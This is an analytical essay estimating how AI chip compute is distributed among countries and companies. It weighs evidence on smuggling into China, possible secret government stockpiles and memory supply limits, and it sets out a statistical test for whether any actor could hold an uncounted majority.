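The truth is probably between the last two rows, because the two sides share some evidence. Five of the twelve diversion cases, with about 9,000 chips, also appear in the list of resale reports. The servers the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may include some of those in the Supermicro indictment, and Epoch AI says it can't tell how many. The overlap doesn't cause double counting, because the model averages the two totals instead of adding them. But a false or exaggerated report about these chips, or a wrong assumption about how many smuggled chips are Blackwells, would push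 both totals in the same direction.

Epoch AI guards against a similar problem in its resale estimate. It splits 2025 into three periods and gives them a shared random factor, because summing independent draws would make the year's range too narrow. It describes no such link between diversion and resale. Adding one would mostly lower the bottom of the interval, and would raise the top by perhaps 200,000 H100e, or 1% of the world's compute.

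### How independent are the other estimates?

CNAS's median estimate is that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024. In its model, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in other countries, while front companies that operate as cloud providers buy large quantities directly and send some of them on. The 90% interval runs from about 17,000 to 780,000 chips, a more than 40-fold range.

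ChinaTalk added its own estimate for 2025, 312,000 H100e, to CNAS's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, and got a cumulative total of 452,000 H100e. It counted each 2024 chip as one H100e, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were older, slower A100s. The 2024 chips amount to about 103,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion, so the total falls to about 415,000.

| Year | Earlier estimate | Chips | H100e | Epoch AI, chips | Epoch AI, H100e |
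|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates differ more in compute than in chips because Epoch AI assumes a newer mix of chips. For 2025, it assumes an average of 1.7 H100e per smuggled chip, compared with 1.4 for ChinaTalk. If ChinaTalk had used the same mix as Epoch AI, its 216,000 chips would equal about 370,000 H100e.

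Each of these estimates falls within the others' intervals, but the three are far from independent. ChinaTalk began with the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI's resale model follows CNAS in its vendor numbers and sales ranges. All three also draw on many of the same newspaper investigations, so one report can move several estimates at once. The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

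### Traces in trade records

Customs records provide evidence that doesn't depend on claims by vendors or prosecutors. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Malaysian and Chinese records of server shipments from Malaysia to China. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of imports, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. We would expect smuggling to produce a gap in this direction, because smugglers have much more reason to mislead customs officers in Malaysia than in China.

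The hardware in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases cost about $15,000 to $18,000 per H100e, and the chips in the Financial Times investigation cost about $23,000 per H100e on the black market. At these prices, the $3.2 billion gap would equal 140,000 to 210,000 H100e if it consisted entirely of AI servers. Some of these chips could already be included in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, so adding the gap to the 282,000 H100e from the list of cases could count some chips twice.

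Trade records also disagree for reasons other than smuggling. An importing country often records where goods were made, while the exporting country records the known destination. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could therefore appear in Chinese records as an import from Malaysia, and in Malaysian records as an export to Hong Kong. CFR's *China's Customs BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* describes how trade through Hong Kong has long distorted American and Chinese records in this way. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the gap between American and Chinese records of China's exports to the United States had widened by $25 billion in one year. That trade is much larger, however, and a lot of goods would have to be rerouted to make one country's figure six times the other's.

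C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual shipments instead. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

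At about $25,000 per chip, the shipments would contain roughly 540 chips. Adding the university purchases brings the total to about 600, around 0.1% of Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips. This count is weak evidence about the overall number, because C4ADS counted only chips that appeared by name in the available documents, so it would miss large shipments inside servers or under false descriptions. The records are useful mainly as evidence of particular transactions, which the models can't provide.

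### The claim of 1.5 gigawatts

In November 2026, SemiAnalysis gave a much larger figure in its newsletter, claiming that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, according to Tom's Hardware. The figure excludes chips such as the H20 that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. SemiAnalysis did not say how many chips or which models were involved, or how it had converted chips into power.

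Without that explanation, the claim could mean very different amounts of compute. Tom's Hardware thinks SemiAnalysis probably multiplied the number of chips by the rated power of each. In that case, 1.5 GW would mean 1.5 million B200s at 1,000 W each, or 2.1 million H200s at 700 W. If the figure is IT power, which also covers servers and networks, it implies far fewer chips.

| Meaning of 1.5 GW | H100e |
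|---|---|
| IT power, all H100s | 1.0 million |
| IT power, at Stargate Abilene's 864 H100e per MW | 1.3 million |
| IT power, all B200s | 1.8 million |
| Rated chip power, all H200s | 2.1 million |
| Rated chip power, all B200s, at 2.5 H100e each | 3.75 million |

The highest figure is hard to believe. At about 2,080 W of IT power per chip, 1.5 million B200s would need 3.1 GW, enough for 18 data centres the size of Huawei's Horinger campus. At $37,000 each, they would have cost about $55 billion, more than a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. By comparison, the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases together involve about $4.2 billion.

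A total of about 1.3 million would be easier to reconcile with the April estimate, because SemiAnalysis wrote almost a year after the date that estimate covers. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100e entered China illegally in 2025. At the same pace, the total would have reached about 1.1 million by the end of October 2026. But nobody has shown that the pace continued, and Epoch AI thought in April that the exposure of several large operations might have slowed it.

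SemiAnalysis also claims that the US Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion about the scale. According to Business Today's summary, the department's joint statement with the Justice Department refers only to alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. At the Supermicro price, 1.3 million H100e would have cost about $23 billion, which fits the official wording, but so would a tenth of that amount.

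### What Nvidia and governments now acknowledge

Nvidia disputed for years that diversion was a real problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called reports of smuggling "fake news" and argued that AI servers were too big to smuggle, according to John Moolenaar, chair of the House of Representatives' committee on China, and GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. Size is a reasonable objection, since such a server can weigh several thousand pounds and Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 chips would fill about 58,000 servers of eight chips each. But companies ship heavy machinery across borders every day, and the Taiwanese prosecutors allege that smugglers moved 74 of these servers by ordinary freight.

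Huang has since changed his position. After his closed interview with members of Congress on 1 December 2026, the Democrat Gregory Meeks said Huang had admitted under oath that some chips had been diverted to China (The Korea Times, *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China*, 2026). Two days later Huang told a Senate committee in public, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Los Angeles Times, *'I need to be more careful'*, 2026).

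Huang gave no estimate of how many chips have been smuggled, and may not have one. He said that Nvidia can see very little after it sells its chips to server makers, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. In the closed interview, he couldn't say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to a Republican summary relayed in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026). His testimony confirms that smuggling happens, but it doesn't help us choose between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e.

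Huang maintains that Nvidia has found no proof of smuggling in the Megaspeed case, though he told senators that the company was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed blocked some inspections. However, a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia responded that the Commerce Department had given it permission.

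Governments in the region have been more cautious. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November that there was no indication Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of the country. His trade ministry added that it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Singapore complained that it had received little information or help from the United States in its investigation.

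If the Malaysian check accounts for all 50,000 missing chips, the list of alleged cases falls from 282,000 H100e to about 171,000. If it shows that they all went to China, the model's allowance for Megaspeed, now a range from zero to 111,000 H100e, would become 111,000. The model's estimate of total smuggling would then rise by about four times the increase in that allowance, because the model scales up detected cases to account for undetected ones.

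## Could a government hold a large stockpile that nobody counts?

Smuggled chips are already part of the world total, because a company sold them before they were smuggled. A government could also hold chips that never entered the total, since a country with its own chip industry could make AI chips and keep them off every public record.

A government could instead buy ordinary chips through companies that public counts list as private. The total would then be right, but some of the chips would be listed under the wrong owner. Or the government could leave the chips with their private owners and use a law or contract to decide what runs on them. In that case, the listed owners would be correct too.

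A government that started with none would need more than 20 million secretly made H100e to exceed the 20 million that analysts know about. If it took over known chips instead, it would need just over 10 million, because each chip it took would also reduce everyone else's total.

### What is public about American government compute

The American government has no category of its own in Epoch AI's ownership data, so its chips end up under other headings. The best-documented chips are in the national laboratories. El Capitan, the supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses for nuclear weapons research, has about 44,500 AMD chips, each with nearly the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a larger machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. Oracle is a partner in that project, and an outside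 analyst could easily count the chips as Oracle's.

Defence and intelligence agencies also rent computing power from private companies. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a contract worth up to $9 billion, which covers ordinary cloud services as well as AI. If the Pentagon spent the full $9 billion evenly over five years renting H100s at $2 an hour each, it would have about 100,000 at a time.

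Amazon's plans are much bigger. In November 2025 the company announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 GW of AI and supercomputing capacity for American government customers, including those that handle top-secret data. If the full 1.3 GW is IT power and Amazon uses it all for B200s, it would support about 1.6 million H100e. Public ownership data would list those chips as Amazon's.

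### What is public about China

In China, state holdings are harder to separate from private ones. State-owned telecommunications companies such as China Mobile run AI data centres, and Epoch AI puts their chips in the same category as those of private firms such as Alibaba.

However, the Chinese government has given a national total. A speech on an official website, which a reader of ChinaTalk's count pointed out, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if 8-bit. Both figures are below ChinaTalk's count of about 1.8 million H100e inside China. An official total might leave out secret sites and perhaps smuggled chips.

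Some Chinese chips are missing from Epoch AI's world total even though nobody is hiding them. ChinaTalk counts about 200,000 H100e from nine designers other than Huawei, including 70,500 from Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head.

Huawei makes far more. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100e, up from 800,000 chips in 2025. Much of its output has depended on foreign parts that it obtained despite export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company, Sophgo. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and Huawei's 910C chip contains two. If every die had worked and gone into a 910C, Huawei could have made 1.45 million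 chips, or about 1.1 million H100e.

Several large sites in western and northern China are still at the planning stage. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's Horinger campus will grow from 81,000 H100e to 141,000 by early 2028. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that a site of about 1 GW in Ulanqab could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects under a national programme that moves data centres to places with cheaper electricity.

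The table separates what a government or company has documented, what journalists or analysts have reported, and what follows only from a calculation.

| Holding or source of chips | Evidence | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | documented | about 44,000 |
| Solstice | documented plan | about 250,000 |
| Pentagon cloud contract | contract documented, chips inferred | about 100,000 if it pays only for H100s |
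| Amazon's government data centres | plan documented, chips inferred | up to 1.6 million |
| Chinese designers other than Huawei | inferred, partly from company reports | about 200,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | inferred | 880,000 |
| Huawei's dies from TSMC | dies reported, chips inferred | up to 1.1 million |
| Horinger | inferred from images and chip data | 81,000 |
| Ulanqab | plan reported, chips inferred | about 480,000 at Horinger's H100e per MW |

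Some rows overlap, because Huawei made the chips at Horinger and has already used many of the TSMC dies.

### Chips that a government can command

A government could gain control of much more compute than this by giving orders to companies. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put national defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and its mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian resources after declaring a defence mobilisation.

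These powers matter most in the countries with the most chips. If about 13.8 million H100e were in the United States at the end of 2025, as import shares suggest, the American government could have reached a majority of the world's compute by taking control of 73% of them. The Chinese government would have had only about 9% of the world's compute even if it had taken control of every chip in China.

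The American order would be very hard to keep secret. AI developers and many smaller customers would lose chips they had rented, and thousands of employees would know why. A smaller order would be easier to hide. A cloud company could hand over a tenth of its chips by delaying its own projects, and its entry in the ownership data would stay the same.

### How many chips could the missing memory supply?

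A government that made chips in secret would still need parts. Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The memory left over in Epoch AI's component check therefore roughly limits how many hidden chips there could be.

Epoch AI estimates in its methodology that the four big American designers did not use 36% of the HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024, or $2.65 billion out of $7.5 billion. Its FAQ gives 38%. Chinese stockpiling probably explains much of the memory they did not use. The American government announced controls on HBM on 2 December and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to China between those dates.

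The table estimates how many Huawei 910C chips all the unattributed memory could have supplied. It uses Epoch AI's assumptions that this older type of HBM cost $12 to $15 per gigabyte and that packaging failures waste 20% of it. Each 910C has 128 GB and counts as 0.77 H100e.

| Step | At $15 per GB | At $12 per GB |
|---|---|---|
| Unattributed memory, last quarter of 2024 | $2.65 billion | $2.65 billion |
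| Quantity | 177 million GB | 221 million GB |
| 910Cs before losses | 1.38 million | 1.73 million |
| 910Cs after losses | 1.10 million | 1.38 million |
| H100e | 850,000 | 1.06 million |

Using 38% instead of 36% would raise the results by about 7%. The choice of chip matters more, because a 910C has about 167 GB of memory for each H100e of computing power, compared with 80 GB for an H100. In chips like the H100, the same memory would have been enough for 2.2 to 2.8 million H100e before losses. But the four American designers were using 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity that quarter, so TSMC could not have packaged many such chips for a secret customer.

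Most of the memory has since gone into chips that analysts count. Epoch AI starts from a Chinese stockpile of 13 million stacks of 16 GB and assumes that Huawei received 80% of them. It then subtracts the memory in the 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025. This leaves enough at the start of 2026 for about 280,000 more 910Cs, or 215,000 H100e. The 20% of the stockpile that didn't go to Huawei could have supplied 200,000 H100e if it also went into 910Cs. A secret programme that had taken both Huawei's remaining memory and that 20% could have made about 400,000 H100e, or 2% of the world's total. Smuggled memory might add 115,000, although Epoch AI calls its estimate of that supply "highly uncertain and speculative".

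A separate limit applies to secret chips made by the supply chain that serves Nvidia. About two-thirds of the world's stock at the end of 2025 was less than a year old, and during that year the four American designers used about 90% of the HBM and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. The leftover HBM was worth about $3.5 billion, which at $15 per gigabyte would be enough for 1.2 million B200s, or 3 million H100e.

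The leftover packaging capacity gives a similar answer. Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers and sold 4.5 million chips that year, or 12 chips per wafer. The unused or unattributed capacity was about 84,000 wafers, enough for 1 million chips at the same rate. If they were all B200s, they would equal about 2.5 million H100e. The rate is probably a little low, because some of Nvidia's wafers went into chips it hadn't yet sold.

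A secret stockpile would probably be much smaller than 2.5 or 3 million H100e, since other chip designers used some of the leftover parts and some capacity stood idle. But the memory limit depends heavily on the estimate of total supply. If the 2025 HBM market was 10% larger than Epoch AI believes, there would be twice as much leftover memory.

Memory is also becoming a less reliable guide to Huawei's output. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the chips use a slower kind of memory instead of HBM. At about half an H100 each, they would provide about 380,000 H100e without any HBM. The memory check also can't detect a government that buys Nvidia chips through a front company, because the memory in those chips is already counted in Nvidia's figures.

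### Estimating China's chips from its workload

Analysts can also estimate how many chips a country needs for its known AI work. ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino did this for China and arrived at 2.8 million H100e, almost the same as his colleague's count of supply.

He estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation and surveillance keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Servers need spare capacity for busy hours, so he assumes that 55% of the chips installed for this work are active at a given moment, which gives 431,000 installed. Training new models takes another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. He estimates that 20% of all the chips China has ever bought are in use at a given moment, because many are still in transit, waiting for installation or held in reserve, so he divides the total by 20%.

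That last step seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle between user requests or training runs. Corvino estimates that training uses 298 million H100e-hours a year, or an average of 34,000 H100e at any time. Adding the 237,000 gives 271,000 H100e that are working. Dividing that figure by 20% gives only 1.4 million.

| Share of China's chips in use | ChinaTalk's total (H100e) | Total based on working chips only |
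|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

If the lower figures are right, the close agreement between ChinaTalk's two estimates depended on this double counting. In either column, the total is three times as high at 10% as at 30%. ChinaTalk says a one-percentage-point change moves its result by about 186,000 H100e, but that is the average over the whole range. Going from 10% to 11% lowers the total by about 500,000, and going from 20% to 21% lowers it by about 130,000.

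This method is poorly suited to finding a secret government programme. Corvino allows 45,000 H100e for government surveillance, military and industrial systems together, and has less confidence in that number than in any other. He writes that military AI "leaves essentially no public trace". Each additional H100e of constant work raises his total by about nine, so an error of 100,000 H100e in this category would change the total by about 900,000. The method would also miss chips that a government kept in a warehouse, because they would create no demand.

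### Would anyone find the data centre?

A government would need buildings and power to use a secret stockpile. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, concludes that hiding a site with 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but that nobody could rule it out with full confidence. It also estimates a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster from the number of chips that can't be traced to the company that owns them. Of 20.2 million chips, 15.7 million can be traced, and much of the remaining 4.5 million probably can be too, which leaves something like a million unaccounted for.

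The one million figure is a judgement rather than a count, and it covers only chips without a known owner. A government that used a well-known company as a front would hide its chips among the 15.7 million instead.

Small sites are much harder to find. A data centre with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, too little for its power use to reveal it, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Developers can increasingly train one model across many separate sites. The work AI chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, and after three years at that rate, 6 MW would support about four times as much compute. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for data centres.

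But a large stockpile would need many small sites. Hiding 1 million H100e at 5,000 per site would take 200 sites. If each had a 99% chance of staying secret, and discoveries were independent, the chance that all 200 stayed secret would be about 13%. Finding one wouldn't reveal the other 199, but investigators could look for the same suppliers and building design elsewhere.

A government might not need a secret building to hide chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how an operator could put undeclared chips in the ordinary server rooms of a declared data centre, build secret rooms for them, or move them during an inspection. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power from satellite images can easily be wrong by 20%, so 20% more chips in a known building might go unnoticed.

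A government could also try to hide chips in an underwater data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that heat would probably reveal one only in very shallow or calm water. The main obstacle is maintenance, because large training runs currently need a lot of repairs by hand. Investigators could also watch the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

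Purchase records may be more useful for finding a hidden stockpile than searching for buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even classified government programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. The argument works well for Nvidia's chips, which pass through several companies in different countries, but it is weaker for Huawei's, because the Chinese government could order a domestic manufacturer to keep a sale secret.

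### The Soviet precedent

Outside estimates of a secret government stock have been badly wrong before. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister for atomic energy, said the Soviet nuclear arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986, about 36% more than the usual Western estimate of 33,000. He also said the stock of highly enriched uranium was more than 1,200 tonnes, far above most outside estimates. Independent analysts have since put the peak at around 40,000 warheads, so the size of the error is uncertain.

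If the true figure were higher than ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e by the same 36%, China would have had access to 3.8 million. Even if all the difference came from secretly made chips, China's share of the world's compute would rise only from 14% to about 18%.

The Soviet Union mined its own uranium, enriched it in closed cities and sold none of its warheads, so Western analysts had no sales figures to work from. Most AI chips, by contrast, come from companies that report their revenue to investors. Warheads can also be stored for decades, while a hoard of chips quickly loses importance as the world's stock grows. A secret stockpile of 1 million H100e would have equalled 15% of the known total at the end of 2024, but only 5% a year later.

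The comparison would be closer if China could make every part of an advanced AI chip at home. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Chinese-made HBM will be enough for Huawei to make only about 1 million H100e a year, or 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario, though, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. The Chinese government could then keep some of Huawei's chips out of public sales data without leaving a gap in foreign suppliers' accounts.

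## Could these errors hide a majority, and for how long?

An undercounted chip model, a front company or a secret stockpile can hide a majority only if the missing compute is enough to raise the owner's share from its estimated level to more than half of the world's total. An error of just over 1 million H100e could be enough for an owner estimated to have 45%, but it would be far too small for one estimated to have 25%.

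### The crossing test

Let A be the actor's stock and R the combined stock of everyone else. The actor's share is A / (A + R), which exceeds one half exactly when A is greater than R. Most errors in these estimates are multiplicative. For example, a wrong chip price changes the count by a percentage rather than by a fixed number. So it is easier to work with the ratio A/R and its natural logarithm, ln(A/R), which is zero when A equals R, negative when the actor has less than half and positive when it has more.

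Suppose the error in an estimate of ln(A/R) follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. At a σ of 0.2, the estimated ratio is typically wrong by about 20%. If the estimator knows nothing else about the actor, the chance that it has crossed the majority line is

Φ( ln(A/R) / σ ),

where A and R are now the estimated stocks. The function Φ(z) gives the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its average. It equals 50% at z = 0, 16% at z = −1 and about 2% at z = −2.

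An actor with an estimated 45% of 20 million H100e has 9 million, and everyone else has 11 million. The natural logarithm of 9/11 is −0.20, so at σ = 0.2 a majority is one standard deviation away, and the chance that the actor actually has one is about 16%. At σ = 0.1 a majority is two standard deviations away, and the chance is 2%. For an actor with an estimated 40%, the split is 8 million to 12 million, the logarithm is −0.41, and the chance at σ = 0.2 is about 2%.

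| Estimated share | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 21% | 34% | 39% |
| 45% | 2% | 16% | 25% |
| 40% | less than 0.01% | 2% | 9% |
| 35% | almost zero | 0.1% | 2% |
| 25% | almost zero | almost zero | 0.01% |

Published intervals suggest which column to use. A 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the spread is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its high end to its low end, divided by 3.29. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two, which implies a spread of 0.21. But those intervals are mostly for one chip in one quarter, and some of the errors average out over an owner's whole stock. For all of Google's TPUs, the interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e implies a spread of only 0.11. Estimates of who uses the chips are less precise. The intervals in Epoch AI's data on users imply spreads of 0.17 for OpenAI, 0.22 for Anthropic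 and 0.28 for Google DeepMind.

The formula depends on two assumptions that matter most when the chance is small. One is that the estimator has no other information. An estimator who knows the actor has been buying through shell companies should raise the result, and one who has seen its audited accounts should lower it.

The other assumption is that large errors are as rare as the normal distribution implies. Suppose that σ is usually 0.1, but that there is a 5% chance of a serious mistake in the method, which raises it to 0.6. For an actor with an estimated 40% share, the chance that the true share is above 50% rises from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 80. For an estimated 25%, it rises from almost zero to about 1 in 600. In both cases, nearly all of the risk comes from mistakes that the published interval doesn't cover.

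### Errors that cancel

The σ in the test measures the error in the ratio of A to R, which may be larger or smaller than the error in either stock. If σ_A and σ_R are the spreads for the two stocks, then

σ² = σ_A² + σ_R² − 2ρσ_Aσ_R.

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors. It is 1 if they always move together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one always rises when the other falls. The table shows how much ρ matters for an actor with an estimated share of 45% when both spreads are 0.2.

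| Correlation ρ | Example of a cause | σ for the ratio | Chance of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | mostly a wrong price for chips that both sides own | 0.09 | 1% |
| 0.5 | a mixture of shared and separate errors | 0.20 | 16% |
| 0 | separate errors in different chips | 0.28 | 24% |
| −1 | chips credited to the wrong side | 0.40 | 31% |

Suppose Nvidia's chips make up two-thirds of both the actor's compute and everyone else's, and their true price is 10% lower than the estimator assumed. Every count of Nvidia chips should then be 11% higher. The estimate of the actor's stock rises from 9 million to about 9.7 million H100e and everyone else's from 11 million to about 11.8 million, so the actor's share is still 45%.

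The error cancels only partly if the actor and the rest of the world own different mixes of chips. Nvidia chips make up about 13 million of the world's 20 million H100e. If all of the actor's 9 million were Nvidia's, the rest of the world would have 4 million H100e of Nvidia chips, and the same correction would raise the actor's share to 46.6%. The correction lowers Google's share from 25% to just under 24%, because Google relies mostly on its own TPUs.

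This is why Epoch AI warns against comparing two companies' intervals directly. Suppose Nvidia sold between 11 and 15 million H100e, one company bought 28% to 32% of them, and another bought 22% to 26%. The first company has between 3.1 and 4.8 million and the second between 2.4 and 3.9 million. The ranges overlap, but the first company has more whatever the total is. The overlap comes from comparing what the first company would have if Nvidia sold 11 million with what the second would have if Nvidia sold 15 million.

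The same mistake can make a majority look more plausible than it is. Comparing the high end of an actor's interval with the low end of everyone else's may mean assuming that Nvidia's prices were both lower and higher than expected.

### Errors that affect one actor

An error in the count of Google's TPUs affects only the estimate of Google's stock, so nothing cancels it. The same is true of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Amazon has an estimated 2 to 3 million of them (You et al.), or about 1.3 to 2 million H100e. If the true number were at either end of that range, the estimate of Amazon's stock would be off by about 330,000 H100e, or less than 2% of the world's total.

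Epoch AI treats the conversion to H100e as only approximate between types of chip, so it can also skew the estimated shares towards one owner. If TPUs did 20% more useful work per H100e than Nvidia's chips, Google's 4 million H100e would be equivalent to 4.8 million, and its share of useful capacity would be about 28% instead of 25%.

If an actor has exactly half of the world's compute but its true stock is a fraction e larger than estimated, its estimated share is only 1 / (2 + e).

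| True stock compared with the estimate | Comparable case | Estimated share when the true share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% larger | top of the interval for Google's TPUs | 47% |
| 20% larger | top of the range for Amazon's Trainium2 chips | 45% |
| 36% larger | the January 2026 revision of Google's TPU compute | 42% |

The last row is the most worrying because it describes a real revision rather than a limit the estimators had set in advance. Before that revision, a company that owned only TPUs and had just reached half of the world's compute would have seemed to have 42%.

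Assigning chips to the wrong owner has a larger effect, because it changes both the actor's stock and everyone else's. If the world's total is 20 million H100e and an actor with an estimated 9 million really has just over 10 million, everyone else has just under 10 million instead of 11 million. The actor then has a majority, with a stock only about 11% larger than estimated.

### Transferred chips and uncounted chips

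Hidden chips can affect an actor's share in the same two ways. Some are already in the world total but credited to someone else. If an actor secretly controls x of these transferred chips, measured in H100e, its true stock is A + x and everyone else's is R − x, so it has a majority when x is greater than (R − A)/2. Other chips are missing from every count, so they add to the actor's stock without reducing anyone else's. The actor needs more than R − A of these for a majority. If it has x transferred chips and y uncounted ones, it has a majority when 2x + y is greater than R − A.

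| Actor | Estimated stock (H100e) | Needed if transferred | Needed if uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actor at 45% | 9 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| Google, at 25% | 5 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| China, at about 10% with smuggled chips | 2 million | 8 million | 16 million |

No known owner has as much as 45% of AI compute, but an actor that did could fairly easily hide the additional compute it needed for a majority. The unnamed owners in "Other" have about 3.3 million H100e of Nvidia chips, and the actor would need to secretly control less than a third of that.

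Even extreme assumptions barely give Google a majority. If Google secretly owned every chip in "Other", it would have 8.3 million H100e, or about 42% of the total. If it had also used all the leftover memory of 2025 to make 3 million uncounted H100e, it would have 11.3 million against everyone else's 11.7 million, still just under half. Raising its TPU count to the top of the interval would add another 500,000 and give it a majority, but the extra TPUs would need some of the same memory, so the two additions partly overlap.

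China is much further from a majority. Chinese companies had roughly 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from about 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI figures from a press report cited in the chip-industry newsletter *Weekly*. Adding the central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e gives about 1.8 million, rounded up to 2 million in the table. With 1.6 million smuggled H100e, the top of the interval, China would have about 2.8 million, or 14% of the total.

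China would have needed nearly 9 million smuggled H100e to reach half of AI compute through smuggling alone. The model of diverted chips includes about 130,000 H100e from known cases, which would then be only about 1.5% of all smuggling. Even the low end of the model's interval for the share of smuggling that becomes public is 10%.

A hidden Chinese majority would also have to include chips credited to other owners. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia did not credit smuggled chips to its largest customers, because most of those chips seem to have passed through server makers or smaller cloud companies in Asia, whose purchases are counted in "Other". If every chip in "Other" were in China, Chinese owners would have about 4.5 million H100e, or 22%. The remaining 5.5 million needed for a majority would have to be missing from the data centres of companies such as Microsoft and Meta.

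The cost would have been hard to hide as well. At $37,000 for a B200, another 8 million H100e would have cost about $117 billion. *Weekly* also cites a forecast by the brokerage Bernstein that Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba would together spend $111 billion in 2026 on data centres and other AI investments.

Chips made in China could be missing from every count, but the known examples are small. Epoch AI's world total for 2025 left out the Chinese designer Cambricon, which a later version of its methodology includes. ChinaTalk counted about 200,000 H100e made by nine Chinese designers other than Huawei, and a secret programme might have made 400,000 more from leftover memory. With both amounts and the highest smuggling figure included, China's share would be about 16%, still split among many companies.

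### Renters

An AI developer can gain control of chips without a sale by renting them. Nobody else can use a rented chip at the same time, so rented chips count twice in the test, like transferred ones. The relevant total is the number of chips running, because nobody can use a chip that hasn't been installed.

OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, when between 12 and 16 million were running. To use half of them, it would have had to rent another 4.3 to 6.3 million. At 2025 rents, that would have cost roughly $44 billion to $110 billion a year, compared with the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, but the number of chips it would need for a majority is growing too.

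OpenAI and Anthropic together may have been using 15% to 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives what it calls a naive illustration, in which they start at 20% and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. On the same assumptions, they would pass half after a little over three years. Epoch AI doesn't expect such growth to continue indefinitely, because once the two companies use most of the world's chips, their growth will depend on how fast the world can make more.

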